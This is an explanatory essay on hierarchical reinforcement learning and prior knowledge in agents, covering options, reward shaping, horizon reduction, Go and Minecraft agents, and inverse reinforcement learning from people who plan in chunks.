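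Suppose a robot has to get from a room to its charger in as few steps as possible, and its programmer has divided the job into leaving the room and then walking to the charger. The west door is 3 steps from the robot and 10 from the charger. The east door is 5 steps from the robot and 4 from the charger. A recursively optimal robot leaves the room the quickest way, by the west door, and takes 13 steps in all. A hierarchically optimal robot leaves by the east door and takes 9. If a hatch would cut the journey to 6 steps but the programmer's hierarchy allows only doors, neither robot will ever use the hatch, although a flat agent, which has no hierarchy, could.

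The programmer can correct the robot's choice of door by giving it a larger local reward for ending at the east door, but this requires knowing in advance which door is better. The problem doesn't arise if a subtask can end in only one state. Dietterich thought earlier researchers hadn't noticed the problem because they had worked with such subtasks.

A hierarchy can also slow learning down, even if the agent keeps all its primitive actions. Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, showed this on a similar four-room grid with the goal near the far corner of the last room. They gave an agent four flawless options, each of which took it to one of the doorways from anywhere on the map. It learned more slowly than a flat agent with no options. Until the agent has found the goal once, it has no reason to prefer one choice to another, so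 it wanders at random. Whenever it picks an option, it ends up at a doorway at least five steps from the goal and loses any progress it had made.

The same options helped when Jong and colleagues restricted their use. One agent received them only after 20 episodes, when it had already learned roughly where the goal was. Another had them from the beginning but couldn't use them in the room that contained the goal. Both learned faster than the flat agent, although the second restriction requires the designer to know which room contains the goal.

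Jong and colleagues also cast doubt on earlier successes, in which several programs had discovered options during training and then learned faster than flat agents. These programs usually worked out a new option's policy by replaying stored experience. When Jong and colleagues gave a flat agent the same amount of replay and no options, it improved just as much.

In a further experiment, the agents started with very high value estimates for anything they hadn't tried, which is a standard way to make an agent explore thoroughly. Options then made no difference to the speed of learning, even when one of them led straight to the goal, because the agent still had to try every primitive action often enough to find out that it was worse. Options did speed up learning when Jong and colleagues removed the primitive actions everywhere except in the goal's room, which cut the number of places where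 the agent made decisions from 104 to fewer than 30. The agent needed less experience because it had fewer choices, but removing choices can also rule out the best policy.

### Where the gains come from

The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* became a well-known test of exploration because its rewards are sparse. In the first room, the player has to climb down ladders and get past a skull to reach a key worth 100 points, then carry the key to a door worth another 300. DQN, a flat agent that had learned many other Atari games from the screen, scored 0, and a larger version averaged 4.16. In *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016) built a manager-and-worker agent called h-DQN that learned to score about 400 by collecting the key and opening the door.

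The manager in h-DQN chooses an object on the screen, and the worker gets an internal reward for reaching it. The worker first practised on randomly chosen objects for about 2.3 million steps. The manager and the worker then trained together for another 2 million steps, and the manager learned to choose the key more often. The agent mastered easy goals first, such as the middle ladder, and then moved on to the key and the lower ladders.

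Kulkarni and colleagues wrote a custom detector that picked out plausible objects, so h-DQN did not have to learn to find objects or that reaching them was worth trying. With a hierarchy and a list of objects, it beat DQN, a flat agent that had neither, but the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Later results make the hierarchy look less important. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI reported an average of about 8,000 points from a flat agent that got extra reward for reaching unfamiliar screens. That agent had no object detector, though it trained on far more experience than h-DQN.

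Kulkarni and colleagues ran a smaller test in which they didn't select the subgoals. Six states stand in a row, and the agent starts in the second. Moving left always works, but an attempt to move right succeeds only half the time and otherwise takes the agent left. The episode ends when the agent reaches the first state, and the reward is 1 if the agent has visited the sixth state and 0.01 otherwise. Even an agent that always tries to go right reaches the sixth state only one time in five, so the best possible average is about 0.21. The flat agent learned to walk left and collect 0.01. The hierarchical agent, which could choose any of the six states as a goal, averaged about 0.13.

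Nachum and colleagues ran more careful experiments to find out why hierarchy helps. Their agents controlled a simulated four-legged robot in four tasks. The robot had to walk to the end of a U-shaped corridor in one task, push an obstacle out of its way in another, and push a small block to a target in the other two. Over 10 million steps of training, the hierarchical agents did well and the non-hierarchical agents made almost no progress.

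There are two broad explanations for such a gap. Hierarchy might make training easier, since the manager makes fewer decisions and chooses between meaningful options, such as places to walk to. Or it might improve exploration, since a robot that heads for a random place reaches more of its environment than one that moves its joints at random.

To separate the two, Nachum and colleagues trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside the hierarchical one, with 30 percent of its training data coming from the hierarchical agent and the rest from its own attempts. When it used multi-step returns, the shadow agent performed about as well as the hierarchical agent, with a slight drop in the corridor task. It should have struggled if hierarchy mainly made training easier.

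Multi-step returns are a standard technique for flat agents. Instead of updating its estimate from one reward and the value of the next state, the agent adds up the rewards from n steps and then uses the value of the state it has reached:

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ)

This resembles the value equation for options, because information travels n steps in a single update. But the agent still chooses every primitive action and has no subgoals. The shadow agent did best with n = 3. Multi-step returns were not enough by themselves, since a flat agent that used them but had to collect all its own data still failed.

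If hierarchy helped mainly by improving exploration, a flat agent that explored well should succeed without hierarchy. Nachum and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they trained one flat agent to earn the task's reward and another to reach randomly chosen places, and switched control between them every few steps. Second, they trained five flat agents on the task's reward and gave control to a randomly chosen one every few steps. Each method matched the hierarchical agents on three of the four tasks, and at least one of the two succeeded on every task. They concluded that most of the benefit of hierarchy in these tasks came from exploration.

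The agent that practised reaching random places still relied on some human help, because its designers had defined its targets as floor coordinates rather than joint angles or anything else it could sense. The five agents had no such hint and needed only the task's reward, so their success is better evidence that an agent can do without subgoals. Both methods borrowed the idea of sticking with one course of behaviour for several steps, and switching at every step usually worked much less well.

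The study covered four related tasks and a few kinds of hierarchy, and it didn't test whether skills learned in one task help in another. Such reuse may be the best reason to have a hierarchy. Klissarov and colleagues compare options to a software library, which takes time to write but saves time on every later program. They warn that discovering a hierarchy can take more experience and computation than solving a single task with a flat agent. Whether an agent can discover useful options for itself with an acceptable amount of experience and computation is a large, separate research question.

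Theoretical work also suggests that the saving depends on the task. Fruit and Lazaric (2017) described simple cases in which an agent with options provably loses much less reward while it learns than an agent with primitive actions. Wen and colleagues (2020) studied tasks with repeating parts. In an office building where many rooms have the same layout, a hierarchical agent can learn to cross one room and apply the result to all of them, while a flat agent that treats every position as new has to learn each room separately. Klissarov and colleagues cite both papers as evidence that a suitable hierarchy makes learning or planning more efficient, but in practice someone has to supply that hierarchy. Nachum and colleagues similarly criticize earlier theory for assuming that the agent already had near-optimal options.

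### Long tasks with a billion steps of data

If hierarchy helps mainly by improving exploration, it should be of little use to an agent that already has excellent data. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in almost this position. It used offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and never acts during training, so it does not explore.

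Park and colleagues chose four simulated robotics tasks that no offline method had been reported to solve. One was to rearrange eight cubes with a robot arm. Two were large versions of the puzzle Lights Out, in which the arm presses buttons on a grid, and the last was to steer a humanoid body through a giant maze. For each task they generated up to one billion transitions, or single steps of experience, about a thousand times as many as researchers in this area normally use. The data came from scripts that moved cubes, pressed buttons or wandered through the maze at random. The researchers also removed other sources of difficulty, for example by giving the agents exact positions instead of camera images.

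None of the four standard methods tested solved all the tasks, even with a billion transitions. On the eight-cube task, all four failed completely. In many cases, more data stopped helping while success rates were still far below 100 percent. The data didn't seem to be the cause, since the same methods generally did well with data from the same scripts when there were only two cubes, or 16 buttons instead of 20 or more.

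Park and colleagues also tried neural networks up to 35 times larger, since larger networks have greatly improved language models. The largest had 591 million parameters and took eight days to train. The larger networks improved performance somewhat on some tasks but sometimes reduced it, and they didn't come close to mastering the full set. None of the other changes they tried, including different network designs and longer training, fixed the problem on all tasks either.

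Park and colleagues blame the horizon, which is the number of steps between a decision and its result. An agent that learns values one step at a time trains each estimate against the next, which is itself slightly wrong, so errors add up over a long task. They tested this on a combination lock much like the 20-step one, but with between 256 and 4,096 steps and with data that covered every step evenly. At 4,096 steps, one-step learning has to pass values back through 4,096 estimates, while learning from 64-step returns reduces that to 64. As the lock got longer, the one-step agent's performance fell faster than the 64-step agent's. Both agents fitted their training targets about equally well, but the one-step agent's values were much further from the true values, and the errors grew with distance from the end. A bigger network gave little or no improvement here either.

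A flat agent that remembers its errors opens the 20-step lock easily, but this experiment shows why that result may not hold for long tasks. The 20-step argument assumes perfect memory. A neural network trained on its own estimates has imperfect memory, and a small error at each step is enough to make its value estimates unreliable over thousands of steps.

A long horizon also makes the policy harder to learn, even if the values are perfect. For example, the right joint movement for a humanoid at the entrance of a maze depends on the layout of the entire maze. In a hierarchical policy, the upper level can choose a nearby point on the way to the exit, so the lower level only has to learn to walk there.

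Park and colleagues tested remedies for the two problems separately and together. Adding only multi-step returns to a flat agent, one with no hierarchy, greatly improved results on many of the tasks. Splitting the policy into two levels also helped significantly, but on a different set of tasks. Without the split, agents struggled to succeed even occasionally on the eight-cube task.

SHARSA is a simple method that combines the two remedies. Its upper level learns from the data which states tend to come a fixed number of steps later on the way to a goal. When the agent has to act, the upper level proposes several such states as subgoals, and a learned value function picks the best one. The lower level imitates the actions that led to similar states in the data. SHARSA, including a variant that applies the same selection to the lower level's actions, was the only method to make substantial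 progress on all four tasks, and it used the original small networks.

SHARSA's subgoals are later states in the recorded data, whereas Kulkarni and colleagues gave h-DQN a list of useful subgoals. SHARSA's designers supplied the division into two levels and the number of steps between subgoals, which is much less specific knowledge about the task. Park and colleagues acknowledge the method's limits. No method they tried mastered all four tasks. Two levels reduce the build-up of errors but don't eliminate it, and extending the approach to many levels remains an open problem. SHARSA also assumes that short stretches of the recorded behaviour are close to optimal, although the variant relaxes this assumption.

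These results conflict less with those of Nachum and colleagues than they first appear to. In both studies, a flat agent gained a great deal from multi-step returns. On some of Park and colleagues' tasks, however, the hierarchical policy gave a further advantage that exploration couldn't explain. Those tasks are much longer and more complicated than walking around a U-shaped corridor, so the benefit may appear only at that scale. The experiments can't rule out that some other flat method would have worked, and Park and colleagues say they lacked the resources to test even larger networks.

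*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that shortening the horizon can discard information that an agent needs to identify the best policy. For example, if an agent records only every tenth state, two routes that meet at those states look the same to it, even if one crosses a busy road in between. The paper identifies three distinct ways the method can fail but leaves open which tasks and datasets are safe.

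*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) identifies another problem in the policy itself, which responds less to information about the goal as the goal gets further away. In its experiments, SHARSA and two other methods of shortening the horizon performed poorly on ordinary-sized datasets. SHARSA's earlier successes relied on far more data and an ideal description of each goal, and the paper acknowledges that adapting the method to ordinary data is difficult. SHARSA's low scores may therefore be partly due to the adaptation.

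## Built-in prior knowledge: its kinds, its effect on the goal, and what it saves

A programmer who writes a hierarchy of subtasks gives the agent knowledge it would otherwise have to discover. Designers can also build knowledge into the agent's initial value estimates, the layout of its neural network, or its reward. Most of this knowledge reduces the experience the agent needs, often by a great deal, but some of it also changes what the agent does once it has finished learning. For example, extra rewards could help a robot learn to bake bread ten times faster, but that is no use if they train it to raise dough and never put it in the oven.

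### Where the knowledge enters

The simplest way to build in prior knowledge is to put it in the agent's starting point. A baking robot might begin with high value estimates for states in which the dough has risen, or with a policy that already includes kneading. In small problems, where the robot is sure to find the best policy eventually, the starting point affects only the speed of learning. With a neural network and limited practice, the effect can last, because a robot that begins with a passable recipe may never try anything different enough to find a better one.

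Designers also build knowledge into the network's architecture. A convolutional network, for example, treats an object the same way wherever it appears in a picture. Architecture doesn't change the reward, but it makes some policies easier to learn and others hard or impossible. If a designer went further and made a robot's network ignore position altogether, the robot would recognize knives sooner but could never learn that a knife at the edge of the table is more dangerous than one in the middle.

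An agent that has the rules of a game, or a model of how its environment responds, can simulate actions without taking them. A correct model doesn't change which policy is best. But if the model wrongly assumes that ovens heat up instantly, a robot that plans with it will put the bread in too soon.

The effect of demonstrations depends on how the designer uses them. If the agent imitates people at first and then learns only from reward, the demonstrations are just another starting point. But some designers keep the imitation going. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent, Dreamer 4, to play the video game Minecraft and penalised it for departing too far from a policy that imitates human players. The penalty keeps the agent's behaviour reasonable, but it also makes imitation part of the objective. If all the players dug for diamonds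 inefficiently, the penalty would pull the agent towards digging that way too.

Extra reward carries the most obvious risk, because it alters the very number that the agent learns to maximize.

### When extra reward changes the goal

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, as quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The learning algorithm had worked well, but the reward was wrong because the agent could collect it on each lap while heading towards the goal and lose nothing on the way back.

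Klassen reduces the problem to a small example. Four places stand in a row, with the goal just beyond the last. Each step between places gives a reward of −1, and the final step into the goal gives 100. Without discounting, a bicycle that starts at the first place and goes straight to the goal gets a total reward of 100 − 3 = 97.

Now suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step forward between places. The direct ride earns 106. But a step forward followed by a step back earns 2 − 1 = 1, so a bicycle that does this once on the way earns 107, and one that does it a thousand times earns 1,106. The bicycle can always earn more by going forward and back again before it finishes, so arriving never maximizes its reward.

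The cure is to charge for going backwards. In the paper that Klassen's slides present, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a general way to do this. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which rates how promising the state is. (Φ is the Greek capital letter phi.) When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

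F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential works like height on a hill. The agent gains reward as it climbs and loses it again as it descends, so it gains nothing by moving in a loop.

To see why this leaves the best policy unchanged, follow an agent through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. The return discounts each step by one more factor of γ, so the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

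The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens at every later state. Only the two ends of the path are left:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer gives the final state a potential of zero, the total is simply −Φ(s₀). In a task that never ends, γⁿ shrinks towards zero and the result is the same, provided that the potentials have an upper and a lower limit. So, for any path that starts at s₀,

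return with shaping = original return − Φ(s₀)

The agent is already in s₀ when it starts choosing, so its choices can't affect Φ(s₀). Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Klassen points out that a policy that is nearly best with shaping is also nearly best without it, which matters in practice because agents seldom find the best policy.

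In the bicycle example, we can give the four places potentials of −9, −6, −3 and 0, and the goal a potential of 0. Each step forward between places now adds 3 to the reward, and each step back subtracts 3. The direct ride still earns 106, the original 97 plus 9. But a step forward followed by a step back now earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as before any shaping, so going back and forth no longer increases the total reward.

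Without the factor γ in the formula, the agent can gain reward by going back and forth. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the designer uses the plain difference in potential instead. A step forward adds 3 to the reward and the step back subtracts 3, but the subtraction comes one step later, so the agent discounts it to 2.97 and gains 0.03 on every loop. Setting the potential to zero at the end matters too, because if a baking episode could end with the dough risen and its potential still high, the robot would keep the bonus without baking anything.

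Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the task, shaping of this form is the only kind sure to preserve the best policy. They traced several well-known failures of shaping to rewards of other forms.

Subgoals can also fit the formula. In one experiment that Klassen describes, an agent on a grid had to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal. The potential was an estimate of the remaining distance, based on how many flags the agent already had. A designer can therefore reward milestones without changing the best policy, as long as the agent's state records which milestones it has reached.

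### Why safe shaping is only a starting guess

Reward shaping that follows Ng and colleagues' formula is equivalent to giving the agent good starting values, as Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*.

The proof concerns agents that learn by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. Suppose Ann's agent receives the shaping reward, while Bob's agent receives none but starts with every estimate in state s higher by Φ(s). Both agents then go through the same experience, moving from s to s′ with an ordinary reward r. Each corrects its estimate in proportion to an error. With Q standing for the estimates of Ann's agent, the two errors are

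Ann's: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Bob's: r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

Here max picks out the best next action a′. Φ(s′) doesn't depend on a′, so it can come outside the maximum, which makes the two errors identical. Both agents then make the same correction, so the estimates of Bob's agent stay higher by exactly Φ(s) however long they learn. That gap is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect which action looks best, or by how much. The two agents therefore behave identically under almost any of the usual rules for choosing actions.

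Safe shaping therefore gives the agent the designer's guess about values gradually. Wiewiora warns that if the starting values are too low, an agent may need a time exponential in the number of states and actions to first reach the goal. If they are too high, the actions it has tried keep looking worse than those it hasn't, so it explores, and in deterministic environments the time grows only polynomially. A cautious designer who gives unfamiliar states a low potential may thus slow the agent down enormously, even though the best policy stays the same.

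The ideal potential is the true value of each state under the best policy. With that potential, the best action in any state has an average shaped reward of zero and every worse action has a negative average, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead. A designer who knew the true values would not need a learning agent, so in practice designers use rough estimates. For a grid where about four in five moves succeed, Klassen estimates the potential as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

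Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, explain what shaping saves in terms of the reward horizon, which is roughly the number of decisions an agent must make before it gets accurate feedback. They construct an algorithm whose learning time grows exponentially with this horizon. The learning time doesn't depend on the total number of states, only on the states that a good policy is likely to visit. Good shaping shortens the horizon, much as the clicks on the second combination lock divided a 20-step search into four short ones.

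Engineers often do without the guarantee. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics rely on simpler bonuses that don't follow the formula, and most studies that found faster learning with the safe form used grids or other small problems. Engineers who use the simpler bonuses have to check in some other way that the robot is still doing the original task.

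### How much people's expectations are worth

People also bring knowledge to a new task, and researchers can measure how much it helps by changing the task so that less of it applies. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) used a small game in which a robot climbs ladders and avoids fire to reach a princess. Forty people given no instructions finished it in just under a minute, with about 3,000 actions. The researchers then redrew the game with unfamiliar textures but kept its rules the same. Another forty people took two minutes and 6,500 actions. A reinforcement learning agent with a curiosity bonus took about 4 million actions on either version.

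For the main experiment, Dubey and colleagues built a larger game resembling *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must collect a key and take it to a door. They made several versions, each removing or contradicting something players would normally expect. A new group of 120 people played each version.

| Version of the game | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
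| Plain coloured blocks in place of the objects | 4.3 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies and fire for ladders | 6.1 |
| Empty space filled in, and platforms and ladders that no longer match each other | 7.6 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 |
| All visual knowledge about objects hidden at once | 20 |

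Turning gravity sideways or reversing the arrow keys raised the time to about three minutes. The last version in the table was so frustrating that many people quit, and the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25. Its 20-minute average probably understates the difficulty.

The most valuable expectations were general. Knowing what a key is for helped players less than expecting that anything that stands out from the background is worth a visit. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of 120 did, but players could still see a few distinct things and use them as subgoals. Once decoys hid the blocks, players had no clear subgoals. The object detector that Kulkarni and colleagues built for h-DQN similarly gave that agent distinct objects to use as subgoals.

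The changes might have made the pictures harder to process for any player, with or without expectations. Dubey and colleagues checked this by training the curiosity agent on altered versions of the small game, since the large one was too hard for it. Most of the changes made no significant difference, but making similar things look different nearly doubled the number of actions the agent needed. The researchers attributed this to the agent's convolutional network, which has a built-in prior for visual similarity.

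These results don't explain the whole gap between people and the agent. On the redrawn small game, the agent still needed about 600 times as many actions as people did. People knew that games have goals, that things fall and that arrow keys move a character, and they may also have learned more from each attempt. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

Expectations can also hurt performance. Dubey and colleagues made a very simple game with a robot, a princess and some rewards hidden in empty space. All thirty people who played assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

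### Go without human games

DeepMind's 2017 paper *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* tests whether an agent can do without human examples altogether. Its program, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play, unlike the earlier version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that earlier version by 100 games to 0. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same basic learning method but started from human games and hand-written descriptions of board positions.

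These matches prove that human games aren't necessary for superhuman Go. They are weaker evidence that human games do harm, because the programs also differed in other ways. DeepMind also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture only to predict human experts' moves. It played better than AlphaGo Zero at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within a day. That result shows the limits of imitation without reward. Nobody ran the most informative comparison, in which two otherwise identical programs both learn from reward and only one starts with human games.

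AlphaGo Zero had a good deal of human knowledge built in, despite the title of its 2017 paper, "Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge." Its designers gave it the exact rules, which it used to look ahead and to score finished games. They also supplied the look-ahead method, Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising lines of play before each move. They matched the network's layout to the grid of the board. Because a Go position is equivalent to its rotations and mirror images, they could also turn every position into eight training examples.

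Later programs dropped some of this help. AlphaZero stopped using the rotation trick, which doesn't work in chess because pawns move in only one direction. It still won 61 percent of its games against AlphaGo Zero. MuZero kept the search but learned its own model of the game for looking ahead, and it matched AlphaZero's strength at Go. During training, its environment still enforced the rules and reported the winner. Go programs had already dropped much more by then. Silver and colleagues recall that earlier Go researchers had treated openings, shape, tactics and endgames as separate problems, each with its own objective.

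Go is an unusually favourable case because self-play works well and a perfect simulator takes almost no compute to run. Minecraft is harder because most random play achieves nothing.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

In Minecraft, players dig up materials and make tools in a randomly generated world of blocks. To get a diamond, a player has to make a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone pickaxe to mine iron, and an iron pickaxe to mine the diamond. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

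Researchers at OpenAI reached this goal in 2022 with a program called VPT (Video PreTraining), which learned from human data. They paid people to play while recording every key press. From these recordings they trained a model to guess the key presses in ordinary videos, then used it to label 270,000 hours of play from YouTube. VPT first imitated the videos and then learned from reward, which took 720 graphics processors nine days. The same reinforcement learning earned almost no reward when it started from a random policy, so VPT's success depended on the human videos. This comparison is about as clean as any in the field.

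DreamerV3 then reached diamonds without any videos. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes how the agent uses a world model, a neural network that learns to predict what the agent will observe after each action. The agent learns by practising on these predictions as well as by playing the game. Hafner and colleagues trained ten copies, each on one graphics processor for about nine days. All ten found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or roughly 1,400 hours of play. None of the other algorithms they trained from scratch found any. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*.

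Hafner and colleagues built DreamerV3's reward from a hand-made sequence of subgoals. The agent earned a point the first time in each episode that it obtained each of twelve items: a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and finally a diamond. Nobody showed the agent how to make a furnace, for example, but it received a point for making one. Scientific American wrote that DreamerV3 "explores everything about the game on its own", in contrast to earlier attempts in which researchers had led systems through the steps, but that description leaves out the subgoals in the reward.

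The agent probably needed the ladder. DreamerV3 used a discount factor of 0.997, so at the start of a game, a single point for a diamond 24,000 steps away would have been worth 0.997²⁴⁰⁰⁰, or less than 10⁻³¹, which is too small for any learning algorithm to distinguish from its own errors. A higher discount factor would increase that value, but it wouldn't help the agent find a diamond.

The points also changed the objective, at least formally. They don't follow Ng and colleagues' formula, since the agent keeps them when the episode ends. An agent that always collects the first eleven items but never finds a diamond gets eleven of the twelve points. DreamerV3 averaged 9.1 points by the end of training and found a diamond in only 0.4 percent of episodes. The conflict is mild in this task because a player needs the other items to get a diamond.

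DreamerV3 had help with the controls too. It could craft an item with a single action, where a human player has to drag materials around a menu. Hafner and colleagues also made blocks easier to break, because an agent that chooses its actions partly at random rarely holds a key down long enough. DreamerV3 was therefore playing a somewhat easier version of the game than VPT, so comparing its one processor with VPT's 720 overstates its advantage.

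Dreamer 4 went back to human data but used far less of it. It learned from 2,541 hours of recorded play and practised only inside its world model. Using the ordinary mouse and keyboard controls, it found diamonds in 0.7 percent of hour-long episodes. Hafner and colleagues compared it with a version of VPT that had learned only by imitation, from about 100 times as much data, and that made sticks in 53 percent of episodes but seldom got further. They also trained an agent on top of Gemma 3, a general model of images and text. It made an iron pickaxe in 11 percent of episodes, against 29 percent for Dreamer 4, so knowledge of this particular game helped more than broad knowledge of the world.

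The researchers supplied subgoals here too. They labelled the recordings with 20 tasks, each with its own reward, and during the test they gave Dreamer 4 the tasks one at a time in a fixed order that led to the diamond. Its 0.7 percent isn't directly comparable with DreamerV3's 0.4 percent, because the controls and episode lengths differed. But DreamerV3 reached diamonds without human demonstrations. VPT's reinforcement learning also rewarded items along the way, so none of the three systems shows that an agent can reach diamonds with a reward for the diamond alone.

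### The case for innate structure, and the reply

Some researchers think agents need much more built-in structure than these programs had. Lake, Ullman and colleagues made the best-known case in 2017, in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. Their example was the Atari game *Frostbite*, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping on ice floes. DQN trained on about 924 hours of play and scored less than a tenth as much as a professional game tester who had practised for two hours. People can also switch immediately to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or beating a friend by as little as possible, without learning the game again. Lake and colleagues attributed people's faster learning and flexibility to an early understanding of objects, physics and other people's minds, from which a learner can build models of new situations. They left open how much of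 this understanding is present at birth.

In *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), Zador put more weight on what animals are born with. He observed that a colt walks within hours and that spiders hatch ready to hunt, long before either could have learned much from reward. He argued that most of what an animal does comes from wiring that its genome specifies. But a genome is far too small to list every connection in a large brain, so it must contain compact rules for building one. If Zador is right, engineers should look for a few powerful design principles rather than try to write down everything an animal knows.

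In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Marcus argued that even AlphaGo Zero, an apparent counterexample, owed much of its success to built-in structure, above all the tree search. He proposed ten things to build into a more general system, including causality and objects that continue to exist over time. Experiments by Dubey and colleagues lend the idea some support, since the expectations that mattered most to their players were roughly the ones that infants acquire first. Babies have a primitive notion of objects by two months, but they take about a year and a half to recognize particular objects quickly.

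Critics reply that built-in structure which helps early in training can limit performance later. The Go results fit this view without proving it. Better evidence comes from image recognition. In 2020, Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google compared convolutional networks with transformers, which have far fewer built-in assumptions about images. The convolutional networks were more accurate with about a million training images, but the transformers were more accurate with 300 million. The convolutional networks' assumptions helped a lot when data was scarce and became a handicap when it was plentiful. Klissarov and colleagues see a similar trade-off in hierarchies.

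This reply is weaker where data stays scarce, as it often does in robotics, because the agent may never get enough data for its built-in assumptions to start to hurt. It is also weaker against assumptions that are exactly true. The symmetry of the Go board could never have misled AlphaGo Zero, although AlphaZero's success shows that a program with enough practice doesn't need it.

Since then, agents without built-in objects or physics have scored well above the results that Lake and colleagues criticized. DreamerV3 scored 41,888 on *Frostbite*, almost ten times the score that Hafner and colleagues list for a human gamer. But it trained on 200 million frames, the same number as DQN, so the gap in sample efficiency that concerned Lake and colleagues remained in that experiment.

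Agents that start with a great deal of knowledge have mostly gotten it from data, as in language-model pretraining, rather than from engineers who wrote down how objects behave. Dreamer 4, for example, learned its world model of Minecraft from recordings of play. To test it, a person tried to carry out 16 tasks inside the model, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, with the model predicting the result of every key press. The person completed 14, compared with five in the best earlier model. Most of this knowledge came from watching, since a version that saw the key presses for only 100 of the 2,541 hours predicted the effects of actions nearly as well. But the model can refer back to only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the player's inventory sometimes blur or turn into something else, whereas Marcus would have built in the assumption that items don't change in this way.

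## How hierarchy and prior knowledge help an agent understand people

Subgoals and prior knowledge can also help an agent work out what people want. A kitchen robot that sees someone take out flour, yeast and water should guess that they are making bread, and turn on the oven. To make that guess, it has to know that people reach goals through subgoals, and that flour and yeast usually end up as bread.

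### Inferring a reward from behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer infers the reward behind the behaviour it sees. Designers use it when they can't write down a reward that captures what people want. It can also improve on imitation. A robot that copies a baker's movements also copies the baker's mistakes, but one that has inferred the baker's goal can look for a better way to reach it.

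Early versions of the method assumed that people act perfectly. A single mistake could then rule out the true reward, so later versions allow for error. A common assumption, known as Boltzmann rationality, is that people choose better actions more often, but not always:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

P(a | s) is the probability that a person in state s takes action a. Q(s, a) is the return they can expect from that action, and the sum runs over all available actions. β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the best action. If β is 0, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose the best.

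Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning uses this formula to compare possible rewards:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(actions | R) × P(R)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A reward R becomes more probable if someone pursuing it would likely have acted as this person did. The prior, P(R), is how plausible R seemed to the observer before seeing any behavior. It is one place where designers can put knowledge about people, such as the fact that people rarely bake in order to dirty the bowls.

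### When people plan in chunks

People usually choose from a few courses of action they know well rather than weighing every action open to them. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of someone who takes a taxi across a city because taxis and walking have always served them well. Borrowing a friend's bicycle might be faster, but it never occurs to them. An observer who assumes the traveler considered the bicycle will conclude that they like sitting in taxis.

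A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose Maria's trip takes 20 minutes by bicycle, 30 by taxi and 60 on foot. The observer counts every ten minutes as a loss of 1, sets β to 2 and considers two hypotheses, that Maria cares only about time or that she also enjoys taxis enough to add 2 to the value of a ride. The formula gives her a 12 percent chance of taking the taxi if she cares only about time, and an 88 percent chance if she also enjoys taxis. Five taxi rides in a row are therefore about 22,000 times as likely if she enjoys taxis.

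But suppose Maria only ever chooses between the taxi and walking. Then she takes the taxi more than 99 percent of the time under either hypothesis, so five rides are almost no evidence about whether she enjoys them. More data would make the first observer's mistake worse, because that observer multiplies the odds by about seven after every ride.

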